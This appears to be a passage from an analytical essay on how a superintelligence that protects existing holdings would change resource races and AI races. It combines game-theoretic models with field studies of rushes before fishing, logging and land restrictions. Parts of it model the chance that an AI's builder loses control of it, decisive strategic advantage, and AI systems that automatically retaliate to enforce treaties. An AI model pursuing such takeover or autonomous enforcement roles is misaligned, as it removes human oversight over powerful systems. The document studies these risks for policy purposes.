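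The premium is so large partly because satisfaction in the model rises with the logarithm of consumption. Future wages then grow as fast as the satisfaction from an extra unit of consumption falls, so the sum in the formula is about 99 times the ratio of wages to consumption. If satisfaction instead followed the curve *1 − 1/w*, which flattens more sharply, and consumption grew by 30% a year, the sum would be only about 3 times that ratio, and the households would have a much weaker reason to race.

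In a model where all households are identical, nobody can get ahead. Suppose instead that one household in a hundred believes the forecasts and the rest expect life to go on as before. The believers could borrow from the sceptics at about 3%, buy capital and end up with a larger share of AI labour. Interest rates might hardly move. The believers' gain would come at the sceptics' expense, so a race among a few households could change who owns what more than a race among all of them. Unequal wealth would also matter, because a family that spends nearly all its income on food and rent cannot save 80% of it.

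In the model, what households do does not affect when transformative AI arrives. One critic objected that savings pay for data centres, which bring the AI closer, so heavy saving might make everyone better off sooner. Maresca accepted the criticism as reasonable, saying that both effects are probably at work and that he had meant to isolate the race. He added that the extra capital would raise later consumption even if the AI never came, and that he did not intend strong claims about social welfare. The critic's point is a good one, but an earlier arrival is a benefit only if the AI is safe, and a savings race would leave less time to make it safe.

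The same critic doubted that AI should enter the model as faster productivity growth with a fixed amount of labour. In reality, a company can get more AI workers by building more chips. Maresca kept the supply fixed to separate the effect of redistribution from the effect of growth, and he leaves it to later research to model AI labour that people can accumulate. If latecomers could build as many AI workers as they liked, they would lose much less by missing the cutoff. A fixed supply better describes land and other things that nobody can make more of.

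In Maresca's model, nobody can take anything by force, before or after the AI arrives. Real savers could have their growing wealth seized in the years before the freeze, when it had no special protection. Lueck and Miceli show that this kind of risk reduces how much people invest, because it lowers the return they expect. A 50% chance of seizure, for example, halves it. Real savers would also spend some of the money that goes into capital in the model on guards and weapons instead.

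The model's cutoff also differs from a freeze because it hands out something new. Households keep their capital whatever happens and compete for AI labour, which goes free of charge to those who already have the most. They would still compete if they could trade the AI labour afterwards, because a free allotment is worth having even for someone who plans to sell it. The closest parallel would be a boundary-preserving AI that divided unclaimed resources in proportion to existing holdings. If it gave everyone an equal share of the solar system instead, λ would be 0 for that part of the prize, and nobody could get more of it by saving.

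### When the spending is a waste

Tullock's formula predicts how much rivals spend, but only some kinds of spending are a pure loss. Saving, for example, builds new capital. Suppose a company hurries to build a power station for 100, and the station earns 3 a year when the money could have earned 5 elsewhere. Society loses 2 a year because of the hurry, much less than the 100 the company spent. Households in Maresca's model also give up consumption but end up with more machines and buildings than they otherwise would.

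Competition to buy land that is already owned, by contrast, mostly transfers wealth. If news of a freeze makes an acre worth 300 instead of 200, buyers will bid its price up to about 300, and the extra 100 goes to the seller. Most of the windfall therefore goes to whoever happened to own land before the news spread. This may be unfair, but it is not rent dissipation, because society loses only the fees and the time people spend on deals. The rush may also be short, because once the price has risen there is little left to gain by buying.

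The formula applies most fully to assets that rivals can get only by occupying or fighting for them, such as unowned seabed or a disputed province. The total amount does not grow, no seller receives the money, and one side's fences and soldiers mostly cancel out the other's. Under the formula, the loss is half the value of the territory with two equal governments and two thirds with three, not counting what the fighting destroys.

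## Models of the AI race when the loser's holdings are protected

In the models discussed so far, the cutoff is set from outside the resource race. A real freeze would come from whoever built the AI, so the AI race and the resource race would overlap, with many of the same governments and companies in both. Models of the AI race mostly weren't designed with a superintelligence that protects existing holdings in mind, but they usually include a number for how badly the losers fare. Changing that number gives an idea of how protection would affect the race.

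### What a team loses when its rival wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability *1 − s*.

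A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets *1 − e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is also the largest risk of disaster a team would accept to win if the alternative were a perfectly safe win for its rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In this model, that means an enmity of at least 0.1.

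Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With *n* teams taking equal care, each wins with probability *1/n*. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning is worth *s × e* more to it than losing. But its AI is also more likely to fail if it wins, which costs it *ε/n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s = μ/(en)*,

and if this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

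With two teams, a maximum capability of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 50%, and at 0.25 it is zero. With five teams, enmity would have to fall to 0.1 to remove the danger.

Protecting the losers' holdings should lower enmity, since losing would then be less bad for a team. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors undervalue waiting because they see coming second as a threat to their existence. A believable guarantee might ease that fear. But enmity covers the whole difference between winning and losing, and even if a loser keeps everything it owns, the winner may still take the rest of the solar system.

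Protection also reduces the chance of disaster less if teams know how capable they are. When each of two teams knows its own capability but not its rival's, the chance of disaster is 83% at an enmity of 1. By the model's formula, it falls only to 78% at 0.5, and to about 67% as enmity approaches zero. In this version, weaker teams take fewer precautions, so a team that becomes more careful may lose to a less careful rival. A guarantee about property does not remove the fear of losing to such a rival, since a disaster would destroy the property too.

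### Companies that choose between speed and safety

A newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. Spreading the same total budget over more firms shifts more of it to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from her school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

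These firms are not racing out of fear that the winner would take their property, so protecting the losers' property would probably do little to slow them unless it also made the prize smaller.

The model also suggests that a rush to stock up on compute before a freeze could make the AI race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are in it. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. Below a critical number of firms, it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above that number, it makes a catastrophe more likely.

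*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to describing protected losers. In its model, each AI laboratory keeps a stake no matter who wins, as long as no catastrophe occurs, and one laboratory also wins a commercial prize. The laboratories decide how much of their compute to put into making AI more capable. Going faster helps a laboratory arrive early, which improves its chance of the prize, but leaves less time for safety research.

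A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan measures danger by adding up the hazard over the whole period, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The reduction that a racing laboratory requires is

*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a head start improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. In Gan's main case, there are three laboratories, *r* is 0.0025, *κ* is 0.075 and *π* is a half. Each month of delay then has to remove 0.083 of hazard. If the laboratories chose a common speed together, 0.0025 would be enough, because none of them could gain on the others.

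*π* falls as the losers' stakes grow relative to the prize. When Gan lowers *π* from one half to one quarter and changes nothing else, the requirement falls to 0.045. The laboratories then put about 8% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 49%. When *π* is three quarters, they put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%.

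The numbers describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example, assumed the 50%, and fitted *κ* to match. The model also holds the stakes fixed, so it leaves out the new reason to spend that a laboratory would have if it could enlarge its stake before a freeze.

Larger stakes can also change how rivals respond when one laboratory slows down a little. With only two laboratories, the rival always slows down too. With three, the other two slow down if the prize is worth more than three times one laboratory's stake, and speed up if it is worth less. Halving *π* makes them speed up in response. A guarantee for losers might therefore slow the whole industry while making it less useful for any one company to hold back alone. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the model with limited budgets, where competitors slow down when a firm credibly commits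 to more safety.

### An offer to respect the loser's sovereignty

William MacAskill applies similar reasoning to countries in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He suggests that the United States find ways to commit to sharing the benefits of AGI and respecting other countries' sovereignty afterwards, so that they feel less need to race. If the commitment were credible and both sides could check compliance, for instance by tracking compute, he thinks China might even let the United States go through the fastest period of AI progress alone. China would be certain of a fairly good outcome, instead of risking an American victory that ended Communist Party rule. With no rival close behind, the United States could slow down when the danger was greatest. MacAskill says this would be hard to ask for.

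*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) models the race without the offer as a game between two countries. If neither races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because racing makes war and accidents more likely. Only the order of the numbers matters. Whatever the other does, each country does better by racing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, like the savings race in Maresca's model.

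Now suppose a guarantee raises the payoff from 0 to 2 for a country that stays out while its rival races. A country whose rival is racing should then stay out, because it gets 2 instead of 1. But a country whose rival stays out should still race, because it gets 4 instead of 3. The guarantee might stop the second country from joining the race, but it would not stop the first from starting it. Stopping the first would require a lower reward for racing alone, so the winner would have to give something up.

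*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result by considering the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If both sides pause, nothing happens. If only one side builds, it either wins or causes doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, neither side would gain by breaking an agreement to pause once the chance of doom passes 10%. How bad losing would be doesn't affect this threshold, because a side that builds alone cannot lose to its rival.

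Protecting the loser's holdings does affect how much each side has to trust the other. Suppose the payoffs are the same and the chance of doom is 20%. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to pause. If a guarantee makes losing no worse than the present, 29% is enough. Protection can't make governments want an agreement, but it could help two that already want one and don't fully trust each other to reach it.

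Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that the level of danger affects whether firms keep racing. In their model, two firms share a risk of disaster whenever the more capable one advances beyond what is currently safe. They race forever if the risk is low, but cannot do so in any equilibrium if it is high.

The guarantee would matter less if winning did not bring much power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate one that was only slightly behind. It might need to be many steps ahead, and its rivals could steal the model, copy it or sabotage the project before then. They note that losing is much less frightening if the winner gains no decisive strategic advantage. The losers would then be strong enough to protect much of what they hold without a guarantee.

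### Half of everything, or an even chance of all of it

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a numerical example of a deal between two great powers, such as the United States and China. Each holds 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both think they are equally likely to win. The deal would give each of them 5,000 units whoever gets ahead.

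The example assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of resources. In base-10 logarithms, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, so a gamble between them at even odds is worth 2 on average. A guaranteed 100 units would be worth the same, and the deal offers each power 5,000. An even split would suit both powers unless one of them had more than about a 92% chance of winning. The favourite would then want a larger share, and the two would have less to gain from any deal. Forethought therefore sees a case for agreeing early, while the odds are still close to even. A power that valued every unit equally would be indifferent between the deal and the gamble, since both would give it about 5,000 units on average.

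Forethought's example does not include a freeze, but one is easy to add. Suppose a boundary-preserving superintelligence arrives whichever power wins and protects both powers' holdings. Of the 10,000 units, 20 are already owned, and the incentives depend on who gets the unclaimed rest. The table below gives one power's gains in base-10 logarithms, still assuming even odds.

| Rule | Gain from winning instead of losing | Gain from doubling one's holdings alone | Gain to each if both double |
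|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection, and the winner takes everything unclaimed | about 3 | about 0.15 | about 0.15 |
| Protection, and unclaimed resources go to each in proportion to holdings | 0 | about 0.12 | 0 |
| Protection, and each gets an equal share of unclaimed resources | 0 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |

If existing holdings are not protected, the winner of the AI race will own everything and the loser almost nothing, whatever they held before. A power therefore has no reason to accumulate resources beforehand, except to improve its chances of winning.

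With protection, the loser keeps its 10 units, which are worth 1. If the winner still takes everything else, the gap between winning and losing shrinks only from 4 to 3. If leaders consider a disaster exactly as bad as an unprotected loss, protection lowers enmity from 1 to 0.75. In the first two-team example above, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 67%.

The same protection gives both powers a reason to acquire more, because extra holdings work like insurance against losing the AI race. A power that doubles its holdings to 20 units is better off by 0.30 if it loses and barely better off if it wins. Its average gain is about 0.15, the same as it would get from raising its chance of winning by five percentage points. One power's doubling does not hurt the other unless the extra units come from something they both need or from a weaker neighbour.

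A proportional split removes the reward for winning the AI race, since each power gets 5,000 units whoever builds the AI. The powers compete over holdings instead. If only one power doubles its holdings, it gets 6,667 units and its rival gets 3,333, which lowers the rival's payoff by 0.18. If both double, each gets 5,000 again, much like the households in Maresca's model.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the assumption that powers value resources logarithmically. A power that valued every unit equally would gain 1,667 units by doubling its holdings while its rival did not under a proportional split, but only about 5 on average if the winner took everything unclaimed. Governments or companies with such aims would race for resources much harder under the proportional rule. They might spend nearly everything they could raise, because their present 10 units are so small compared with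 the prize.

With an equal split, both incentives almost disappear. Each power gets close to 5,000 units whether it builds the AI or not, and another 10 units would make no noticeable difference. The two powers would still have to decide who else counts as a recipient. If every state got the same share, for example, a country could gain by splitting into several. Dividing by population would also remove any reason to hurry now, provided everyone believed the rule would last.

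All of this assumes that the unclaimed resources are worth far more than what anybody holds. The Sun, for example, gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If the unclaimed resources were worthless, protecting existing holdings would be enough to close the gap between winning and losing. In Forethought's earlier essay, MacAskill points out that a country with a temporary technological lead could use resources from space to outgrow all the others without attacking anyone. He suggests delaying such claims or restricting them by treaty. Without such limits, a promise to respect sovereignty would leave much of the AI race in place.

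### Who would choose the date

The table takes the date of the freeze as given, but the two powers might disagree strongly about it. Suppose the first holds 20 units and grows by 2% a year, while the second holds 10 and grows by 8%. Under a proportional split, a freeze today would give the first power two thirds of everything. After about 12 years they would hold equal amounts, and after 24 years the second power would get two thirds. At the start, each year of delay moves a little over 1% of the total from the first power to the second, so the first wants an early freeze and the second wants a late one.

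Whoever builds the AI can probably decide when to switch it on, so control of the date would be one of the rewards for winning the AI race, even if the AI treated all holdings alike. If the larger power were ahead in AI, it would have a reason to finish quickly and might skip safety tests to do so. If the faster-growing power were ahead, it would have a reason to finish the AI but wait to switch it on, which would leave more time for testing as long as its rival did not catch up.

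The most dangerous case may be a large, slow-growing power that is about to finish the AI while a faster-growing rival is well behind. The rival would expect to become the larger of the two in about a decade, and the freeze would permanently prevent that, so it would gain a lot from even a modest delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states to consider sabotage, and even missile strikes on data centres, if a competitor is about to gain a decisive advantage. An AI that promised to leave the rival's present holdings alone would not remove this motive, because the rival would still lose its expected gains.

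Governments could stop the builder from choosing the date, for example with a treaty under which the AI starts work once it has passed certain tests. That would leave less room for manipulation but give everyone a clearer deadline to prepare for. A surprise freeze would leave outsiders no time to rush, though the builder and its friends could still buy land or mines beforehand. Using holdings recorded in a past year, like last summer's grazing records in Ada's county, would avoid both problems. The two powers would then argue about which year to use, and the larger power would prefer an early year for the same reason it prefers an early freeze.

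### Why a winner would keep its word

A promise made before the AI race ends has to hold after one side has won. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have explained many wars by the difficulty of making such promises. Two states may both prefer a settlement to a war, but if one is growing stronger, it cannot easily commit to honouring the terms later, so the other may attack while it still has a chance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly think a preventive war over AGI is especially plausible if the leading country will not, or cannot, credibly commit in advance not to dominate its adversaries.

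In Forethought's example, a winner who breaks the deal goes from 5,000 units to 10,000. This adds only 0.30 on the logarithmic scale, so the winner would keep the deal if breaking it carried an 8% chance of falling to 1 unit. A winner who valued every unit equally would keep it only if that chance were 50%. Neither risk would deter a winner with a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody could impose it.

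Forethought considers several ways around this. The two powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither ever gains a decisive advantage and each can punish small violations by the other. This would require that each can see the other's strength, that no single move is decisive, and that both care enough about the future. Arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union worked in a similar way. One limited defences against missiles, so that both countries stayed vulnerable and neither could safely strike first. The arrangement could fail if a country developed a decisive technology in secret.

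Each power could also have its own AI systems enforce the deal. These systems might retaliate automatically if the other side broke the terms, or damage their own country if its leaders did. Each side would have to verify that the other's systems worked as described, which could be as hard as watching for violations directly.

Another option is for the two powers to jointly build an impartial military, run by AI systems that are bound to enforce the agreement. This option is the closest to a boundary-preserving superintelligence. In the past, any world police strong enough to enforce such an agreement would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture, but Forethought suggests that AI systems designed by both sides might be tamper-proof and easy to check. The two countries could also merge some of their functions, as European states have done with trade and currency, until neither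 could manage well without the other. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

The protector's effect on the race depends heavily on when it is built. If the United States built it alone after winning, China would have only an American promise until then, which would do little to calm the race. A jointly built protector could reassure both sides, but only if they finished it, or at least made it impossible to abandon, before either pulled ahead.

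*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pact between two countries to restrain AI holds only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and that this time runs out faster when the countries are more alike. In Forethought's example, evenly matched powers also gain the most from sharing resources, so the most attractive deals might be among the hardest to keep. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more trouble keeping to a slow pace if they can hide their latest capabilities for a while. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what should happen after they detect a violation.

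If a proportional split moved competition from AI to holdings, the competition might be easier to police, because power stations and mines are harder to hide than better software. MacAskill suggests that the United States could pledge to limit how much new electricity generation it builds each year, and that China might follow if it saw the pledge kept. He thinks few leaders want an economy that doubles every six months, so both countries might prefer the limit. Under a proportional split, governments would also have to watch for seizures of territory.

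Leaders might find it easier to sign a deal that ends on a fixed date. MacAskill recommends explicitly temporary commitments on questions that nobody yet knows enough to settle permanently, including how to use space. He cites Intelsat, an international satellite project whose initial interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

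An end date would create another deadline. Forethought warns that if two powers know their deal will soon expire, they may race for the strongest bargaining position, and the deal may collapse before it expires. A twenty-year freeze would protect everyone's land from seizure while each side built up its economy and forces for the next negotiation. The parties could reduce this danger by agreeing at the start that the old shares stay in force until everyone accepts new ones. But that would give whoever was ahead at the first freeze a veto over any change, which would strengthen the incentive to race for resources before it.

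## Field studies and experiments on rushes before announced restrictions

In theory, governments and companies would compete for holdings if they expected a freeze to reward having them. Nobody can observe such a freeze, but people have often had warning of smaller restrictions, such as bans on fishing or logging. A fishing ban resembles a freeze in that boats can take nothing once it starts, but their owners keep whatever they caught before. Economists have measured how much people rushed before several such restrictions. People more than doubled their activity in one case and hardly changed it in others.

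### Sixteen months' notice in the Pacific

On 1 January 2015, Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, an area of the central Pacific about the size of California, to all commercial fishing. To study what fishing boats did beforehand, McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *The blue paradox*, used satellite tracking to count the daily hours of fishing per 1,000 square kilometres from 2012 to 2016. Software inferred from each boat's movements whether it was fishing. They dated the warning to 1 September 2013, when a mention of a full closure first appears in Google search records.

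Because fishing rises and falls for many reasons, the study compared the reserve with the waters around Kiribati's other two island chains, the Line and Gilbert Islands. These lie 500 to 1,000 kilometres away, and boats there catch mostly the same kinds of tuna under similar rules. Fishing in the two areas followed nearly the same trend until August 2013, then rose in the future reserve but not in the comparison area. The extra fishing was an increase of 130%, and the ban took a year and a half to make up for it.

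McDermott and his co-authors found a statistically significant difference from late 2013 until the closure, using 90% confidence intervals. The intervals account for noise in the daily counts, but not for a separate change in one of the two areas, such as tuna moving from one to the other. Adjusting for sea temperature, which affects where tuna go, made no real difference. The true effect could also be larger than 130%, because the area had been under weaker protection since 2008 and the data start too late to show any rush before then.

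An apparent rush by Atlantic tuna boats in the autumn of 2016 was due to good fishing conditions, not a coming closure. The boats had two months' notice that the Northeast Canyons and Seamounts monument, off New England, would close to them. Several appeared inside it, although none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* reports that fishing just outside the monument rose by a similar amount, because conditions were good throughout the area. Squid and mackerel boats had little chance to rush, since their main seasons fell outside the two months. The case shows that simple before-and-after counts can mislead, but it is weak evidence about what happens when people have years to prepare.

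The Phoenix Islands rush is surprising because, where anyone may fish, boats should keep arriving until another trip earns nothing, leaving no profit to rush for. McDermott and colleagues suggest that the fishery had not yet reached that point, or that some boats had privileges others lacked. For example, Kiribati sold a limited number of fishing days to one type of tuna vessel, and experienced crews knew the best places. Each fleet increased its fishing roughly in proportion to how much it had already fished there, so the boats already present gained most from the warning.

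### Cutting pines before the woodpeckers arrive

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids American landowners to damage the habitat of a listed species, but only if the species already lives on their land. Other owners know that the restriction could come to apply to them, but not when. One listed species, the red-cockaded woodpecker, prefers to nest in pines more than 70 years old and can travel up to 15 miles to find a home. Under guidelines from 1985, an owner had to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony, which could mean giving up $30,000 to $200,000 worth of timber. An owner whose pines were maturing could legally avoid this risk by cutting them before any birds arrived.

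Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, express the owner's choice as a simple rule. Cutting early pays if

*g × d × (B − A) > C*.

Here *g* is the chance that woodpeckers move in, *d* is the chance that the government then finds them, *B* is what the timber would earn, *A* is what the land could still earn under the restrictions (for instance, from selling pine needles as mulch), and *C* is the cost of cutting too soon. If the restrictions would cost an owner $100,000 and the chance of both events is 5%, the owner should cut early if doing so costs less than $5,000.

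Lueck and Michael tested the rule using 1,199 randomly selected private plots in North Carolina, which the Forest Service surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners cut the trees on 32% of the plots between the surveys. Lueck and Michael measured each plot's risk of restrictions by the number of woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 or 15 miles, and allowed for the age, species and value of the trees. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being cut if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171, the average for the area where the birds are most common.

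The statistical support for this difference is moderate. The 10- and 15-mile measures pass one-tailed tests, which look only for an effect in the predicted direction, but the 5-mile measure does not. Some of the plots closest to the birds may already have been under restrictions, which would hide part of the effect. One of the 15-mile estimates is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it would fail the more usual two-tailed test at the 5% level. The birds are also concentrated in one region, the Sandhills, and owners there may differ from others in ways the data do not capture. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang 2004) adds some support, reporting that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were especially inclined to cut timber and to clear whole stands at once.

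Trees in areas with many woodpecker colonies were about two and a half to three years younger when owners cut them. Lueck and Michael doubt that every owner cut slightly sooner. If just one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner known for his dispute with the government, shortened his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40. The extra cutting came to between 5,090 and 15,144 acres, at most 1.6% of the suitable pine forest in the southern coastal plain. Even so, that land might have housed 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions, in a state with roughly 1,000.

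The rush to cut seems to have faded once the threat of restrictions did. In 1992, the government drafted rules that roughly halved the old pine forest an owner had to keep for each colony. Three years later it began the Safe Harbor programme, under which owners who protected an agreed number of birds faced no further restrictions if more arrived. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a draft paper by Lueck and Michael (2004), found little evidence of early cutting in a survey of 530 owners that covered the mid-1990s.

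The gentler rules may not fully explain the result, because the survey covered only owners who did not run sawmills or other wood-processing plants. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998) had earlier found that timber companies responded to the risk of woodpeckers but that owners of this kind did not. They might have left their trees standing in the 1990s under any rules.

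### A cutoff that kept moving

Public land in the Brazilian Amazon offers a closer parallel to a freeze, because people there compete to own the land itself. Someone who occupies public land illegally can often apply for a title later, and clearing the forest is the usual way to show that the land is in use. In the 1980s, clearing half a plot could be enough. To discourage newcomers, federal law now limits eligibility to people who arrived before a certain past year. Ada's county would use the same remedy if it divided the field according to last summer's grazing records.

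A cutoff date works only if people expect it to stay fixed. Brito and Almeida (2026), in *Legal incentives for public land grabbing via deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, examined the land laws of the federal government and all nine Amazonian states. A 2017 law moved the federal cutoff from 2004 to 2011, and a temporary measure moved it to 2018 for about six months before lapsing. The state of Roraima moved its own cutoff from 2009 to 2017, and five other states have none. Brito told the news site Brasil de Fato that every such change sends the message that the law can change again to favour occupiers.

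*Land grabbing in the Brazilian Amazon*, by Carrero and colleagues, studied a frontier where 90.5% of the claimed land was claimed illegally. Legal changes up to 2017 had legalised only 4.2% of the area illegally claimed in 2014. But even a small chance of legalisation can be enough to encourage illegal claims when the potential profit is this large. In 2021, the state of Pará cut its price for public land to about 1.2% of the average market price.

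None of this measures how much extra forest people cleared because they expected the date to move. In *Stimulus for land grabbing and deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, Brito, Barreto and colleagues (2019) projected that 1.1 to 1.6 million hectares would be at risk of clearing by 2027 after the change in the law.

Sant'Anna, Bragança and colleagues (2026), in *Land Grabbing and Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, have the best data on what people did. They followed 218,878 properties from 2012 to 2021 and compared forest clearing on public land, where occupiers hope for titles, with clearing on private land. Clearing followed similar trends on both until January 2019, when Jair Bolsonaro, who favoured legalising occupiers' claims, became president. It then rose more on public land than on private land, by 0.22 standard deviations of a property's year-to-year clearing. This extra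 clearing came to about 194,000 hectares over three years, or 6.4% of all clearing in the region. The increase was especially large on land in a federal titling programme whose occupiers were still waiting for their titles.

In 2018, the year after Congress moved the cutoff, public land showed no such increase. Occupiers apparently responded less to the new date than to a president who seemed to support them. But Bolsonaro's arrival made titles look more likely and also made punishment look less likely, as environmental fines in 2019 were the lowest in at least 11 years. The comparison cannot separate these two effects, so some of the 194,000 hectares may have nothing to do with hopes of ownership.

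### Coal that stayed in the ground

Owners of coal, oil and gas face a similar choice when they expect stricter climate policy to reduce demand later. They may sell more now, so a policy meant to cut emissions could raise them first. Economists call this the green paradox. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should We Be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, looked for it in the period before the Acid Rain Program, which Congress passed in 1990, began limiting sulphur dioxide from American power stations in 1995.

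Coal prices fell between the two dates, as the theory predicts. Power stations may have burned somewhat more coal, but there was no evidence that they burned more high-sulphur coal, whose owners had the most to lose. The researchers credit market conditions and other regulations with preventing a rush. Physical limits probably help too in cases like this. A fishing boat can sail to different waters in days, but a mine may need new shafts before it can produce much more, and a power station has a limited number of furnaces.

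### Rivals in the laboratory

Field studies rarely show what people expected or how many rivals they thought they had, but experimenters can control both. In *Preemption Games: Theory and Experiment* (2010), Anderson, Friedman and Oprea gave volunteers an investment opportunity whose value rose and fell at random. Whoever invested first took all of it, and players knew their own cost of investing but not their rivals' costs.

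A player with no rivals does best to wait to invest until the value is well above the cost, and to wait longer if the value is more volatile. In the experiment, competition drastically lowered the value at which players invested, and the player with the lowest cost usually invested first. Competing players also paid little attention to volatility. Investors might be expected to hold back until they know more about a freeze, but rivals who fear losing an asset to each other may not wait. However, players in the experiment were uncertain about the size of the prize but knew the rules, while investors facing a freeze may be unsure of its rules.

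Sheremeta found in his review that volunteers in laboratory contests also tend to spend more than the raffle formula predicts. Together, the two kinds of experiment suggest that competitors will act early and overpay. They are a poor guide to the size of these effects, because volunteers play for small sums and can only compete or wait. Landowners have other uses for their land, and many in North Carolina hunted quail among their old pines.

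### What would carry over to a superintelligence

Nobody can predict the date of a superintelligence as confidently as people could predict the restrictions in these cases. The fishing fleets had sixteen months of warning and eventually a fixed date. North Carolina had an even sharper rush in 1999, when the state proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. According to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount in a few months.

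The woodpecker case suggests what happens when restrictions have no set date. In the model in Lueck and Michael's 2004 draft, a constant yearly chance of restrictions affects an owner like a higher interest rate, creating a small, steady incentive to cut sooner. If the interest rate is 4% and the chance of restrictions is 2% a year, the owner keeps the trees only while their value grows by more than about 6% a year, leaving aside the value of later crops.

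The incentive may be even weaker for someone acquiring assets ahead of a freeze. An owner who cuts his pines is safe from restrictions for decades, but someone who buys a poor field in the hope of a freeze gives up better returns every year until it comes. If the field loses 2 a year compared with other investments and a freeze would add 50 to its value, holding it makes sense only when the chance of a freeze that year is above 4%. Most buyers would therefore want to wait until the freeze seemed close, provided they could still buy then. A credible announcement, such as a treaty with a start date, could turn this slow accumulation into something closer to the rush in the last year of fishing in the Phoenix Islands.

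Acting early was easy in these cases. Boats that already fished nearby could simply fish more. Many pine owners lost little by cutting early, because the best age for commercial timber is only 30 to 35 years. In Boiling Spring Lakes, a small city in North Carolina, officials issued 368 timber-cutting permits within months, largely because owners feared woodpecker rules, according to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

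People do not rush when acting early is expensive or they have no right to do it. Timber companies that bought trees from national forests in the Pacific Northwest did not control the land, and logging there fell when the Endangered Species Act began to restrict it. A freeze on holdings would probably also set off a rush for some assets and not others. Investors can buy farmland or mineral rights in weeks. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so a late warning would do little to increase their number, though it might raise the price of existing ones. Seizing territory costs far more than buying land or building factories, though armies have sometimes hurried to do it before a ceasefire.

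**Open access.** A tenth of the Amazon is public land with no assigned purpose, and a quarter of the region's deforestation happens there, according to the World Bank's *One way to curb land grabbing in the Amazon*. People can rush to take such land because they don't need an owner's consent. But the pine owners also hurried, even though they had secure titles and no neighbour could have taken their trees, because they feared the government. A rush therefore doesn't require open access, although open access makes it more wasteful.

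Most valuable land on Earth already belongs to someone, so this feature applies mainly to the deep seabed, disputed territory and space. The Phoenix Islands case suggests that if newcomers need equipment and experience, the actors already operating in such places would probably take most of what is left.

**Belief that late gains will count.** The fishing fleets ran no risk of losing their gains, because nobody was going to take back tuna they had already sold. Occupiers in the Amazon do risk losing their land, and how much forest they clear seems to depend on who is in power. A superintelligence might be far better than any land registry at working out who held what in earlier years, so its builders could credibly refuse to protect recent acquisitions, which would remove most of the reason to hurry.

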